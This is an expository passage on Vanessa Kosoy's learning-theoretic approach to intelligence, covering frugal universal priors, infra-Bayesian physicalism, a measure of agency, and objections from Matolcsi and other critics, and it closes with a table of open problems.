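A real agent with the right hypotheses must also be able to use them in a reasonable time. Kosoy hopes to find a *frugal universal prior*, which would cover a very wide range of environments, favour simple ones and still allow efficient learning and planning. Known priors lack at least one of these properties. AIXI's prior is broad but not computable, while efficient methods for environments with few states don't work in a realistic world.

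A prior limited to short programs that run quickly still includes modern ciphers. With a 128-bit key, a cipher produces output that looks random to anyone without the key, and there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ keys to try. If such ciphers are secure, no efficient agent can learn to predict every short, fast program. A frugal prior must therefore either exclude ciphers or allow the agent to fail at predicting them, while keeping the regularities that people can learn.

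A definition of efficiency must also limit how long a learner can take to start acting well. Suppose a learner needs 2¹⁰⁰ steps of computation to solve a problem. It could spread the calculation over its first 2¹⁰⁰ steps, acting badly throughout, and act well from then on. It would compute little at each step and its average regret would go to zero, but it would be useless for about 10³⁰ steps. Kosoy and Pathak exclude this trick by requiring regret to stay below T^(1−α) times a polynomial in the size of the problem, for some fixed α above zero.

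Kosoy's best candidates for a frugal prior are languages that build large environments from simple parts. They include the language of independent parts and slow processes, diagrams of connected machines, and a logic whose statements can leave probabilities partly unspecified. Kosoy also thinks that deep learning, which trains large artificial neural networks on data, may already use something like a frugal prior. If so, theorists would need to describe a prior that engineers found by experiment, which they can't yet do.

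It also matters whether the simple description has to be of the agent's observations or of the world. AIXI looks for a short program that generates its own observations. Physicists look for simple laws of the world, which become extremely complicated when rewritten as a rule for the colours on one person's retina. Kosoy's *infra-Bayesian physicalism* tries to state hypotheses about the world without taking any particular observer's position. Matolcsi found the approach promising but wasn't fully convinced. He noted that its hypotheses also have to cover the results of computations, so they would not be short either.

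### Agents with unknown goals

The Legg-Hutter measure scores an agent by rewards that are part of each environment. People and animals have no such list of rewards, and they pursue their goals imperfectly. Inferring their goals from behaviour is difficult because any behaviour counts as success for some goal, just as a rock succeeds perfectly if its goal is to lie still. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann have argued that, for this reason, behaviour alone can't reveal an agent's goals.

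Kosoy's proposed measure penalises contrived goals. For a policy π, choose a goal U and a reference machine M, which determines a simplicity prior. Then calculate

The intelligence of π can be measured as the length of the shortest program that achieves U at least as well as π does, minus the length of the shortest description of U and M.

The agency of π is the highest value this can reach over all choices of U and M. Suppose it takes 1,000 bits to describe the goal of winning at Go together with a suitable prior, and no program shorter than 50,000 bits plays as well as a certain player. That player's agency is at least 49,000. The goal of making exactly the moves this player makes would take about 50,000 bits to describe, so it would give a value of about zero. The rock's agency is also about zero, because a program that does nothing is very short and achieves any goal as well as the rock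 does.

One reader objected that some very strong optimisers have short programs. For example, an approximation of AIXI that improves as a number n increases would be very strong if n were too large for any computer to count to. A short formula can specify such a number, so the whole program might have only 2,000 bits. An agent's score can't exceed the length of its program by more than a small constant, because that program always achieves U as well as the agent does. The approximation would therefore score far below the Go player, despite being much better at achieving goals in general.

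Kosoy accepted the point and called the current measure a toy model. A more realistic one would count running time as well as length. For example, if doubling the running time added one bit, a 2,000-bit program that ran for 2^100,000 steps would count as 102,000 bits long. This change seems reasonable, but it makes the measure depend on a satisfactory theory of limited computation, which doesn't exist yet.

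The measure also doesn't yet provide a way to identify goals. Kosoy conjectured that if the same policy is AIXI's best policy for two computable goals, the goals must be essentially the same, at least locally. A reader asked about goals that differ only in situations the policy never reaches, and Kosoy agreed that the conjecture was false as stated, though a weaker version might hold. Like the Legg-Hutter measure, Kosoy's measure evaluates performance only on average over a simplicity prior.

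Many goals also concern things that the agent never observes. For example, a donor may want fewer people to catch malaria, and false reports of fewer cases don't achieve that. Suppose the donor can give to charity A or charity B each month. Only one of them prevents malaria, but both always send the same reports. The donor can switch at any time, so there is no trap. But the donor can never learn which charity works, and the regrets in the two possible worlds add up to 1, as on the two-button panel. For goals like this, a guarantee also has to assume that the agent's observations eventually reveal what matters to the goal.

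### Is there a simple theory to find?

Each of these proposals depends on intelligence having a compact mathematical description. Kosoy agrees that some subjects, such as Rococo architecture, have no such description. She considers intelligence a better candidate because it is a natural concept with a large effect on the physical world. She is less confident that a simple algorithm can produce intelligence.

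In the 2018 discussion, the suggestion that intelligence is a collection of many partial methods came with a comparison to the human body. On this view, the body has no simple core that explains how people can handle an enormous variety of objects, only many features that each help with a range of tasks. Kosoy replied that the body does have a core, consisting of a spine, jointed limbs and hands with fingers, and that the other details mostly improve efficiency. She expected intelligence to have a core too, if a theory ignores polynomial differences in running time.

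But those differences can be enormous. For a problem of size n = 1,000, a method that takes n³ steps is a million times slower than one that takes n steps, and an animal that took a million times as long to notice a predator would not survive. A theory at Kosoy's level of detail could explain why intelligence is possible but miss much of what makes real agents perform well.

Matolcsi doubted that real agents are close enough to any ideal for such a theory to be useful. Idealisation works in chess. A grandmaster and a chess program choose their moves very differently, but both approximate perfect play, so we can predict that neither will fall for a four-move checkmate. But Matolcsi thought that Napoleon resembled an ideal agent only in having some goals and beliefs and usually acting on them, so knowing how Bayesian and infra-Bayesian agents differ would not have helped British generals predict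 him. This is a strong objection to using the theory to predict a particular agent, but a weaker one to using it to explain why intelligence works in general. Natural selection, for example, explains why animals suit their surroundings without predicting what any one animal will do next.

Another researcher doubted that strong guarantees exist for human-level learning. A learner at that level has to invent concepts, such as entropy, that nobody listed in advance, and nobody knows how many it will need or how hard they will be to find. Kosoy answered that a theorem can cover every case without anyone listing the cases, and that the programmers of AlphaGo, a program that beat the world's best Go players, did not foresee its strategies either. She regards human brains and deep learning as evidence that powerful learning algorithms exist. Since no algorithm can learn everything, these algorithms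 must learn some class of problems well, and the wide range of things they can learn suggests to her that this class has a simple description.

The existence of such a class proves little, because "whatever human brains can learn" is one. The dispute is over whether anyone can describe the class much more briefly than by describing a brain. Deep learning gives Kosoy some support, since engineers use similar training methods for text, images and games. But the sceptic could fairly point out that nobody has a performance guarantee for AlphaGo or the brain.

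| Requirement | Proposal | What theorists have proved | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't demand the impossible | Separate structured information from randomness | The password game rules out the simplest bound | A bound of the proposed form |
| Allow for a world larger than the agent | Infra-Bayesian hypotheses | √T regret for some bandits and episodic tasks, with an efficient algorithm in one linear case | Efficient methods for richer worlds, and a treatment of traps |
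| Allow for a world larger than the agent | Regret that grows with distance from the nearest hypothesis | Bounds for some kinds of learner | Hypotheses that stay close to a realistic world |
| Work with limited computation | A frugal universal prior | Efficient planning in some environments built from simple parts | A prior that is both broad and efficiently learnable |
| Cover imperfect agents with unknown goals | Kosoy's measure of agency | Simple limits on the score | A version that counts running time, and a way to identify goals |
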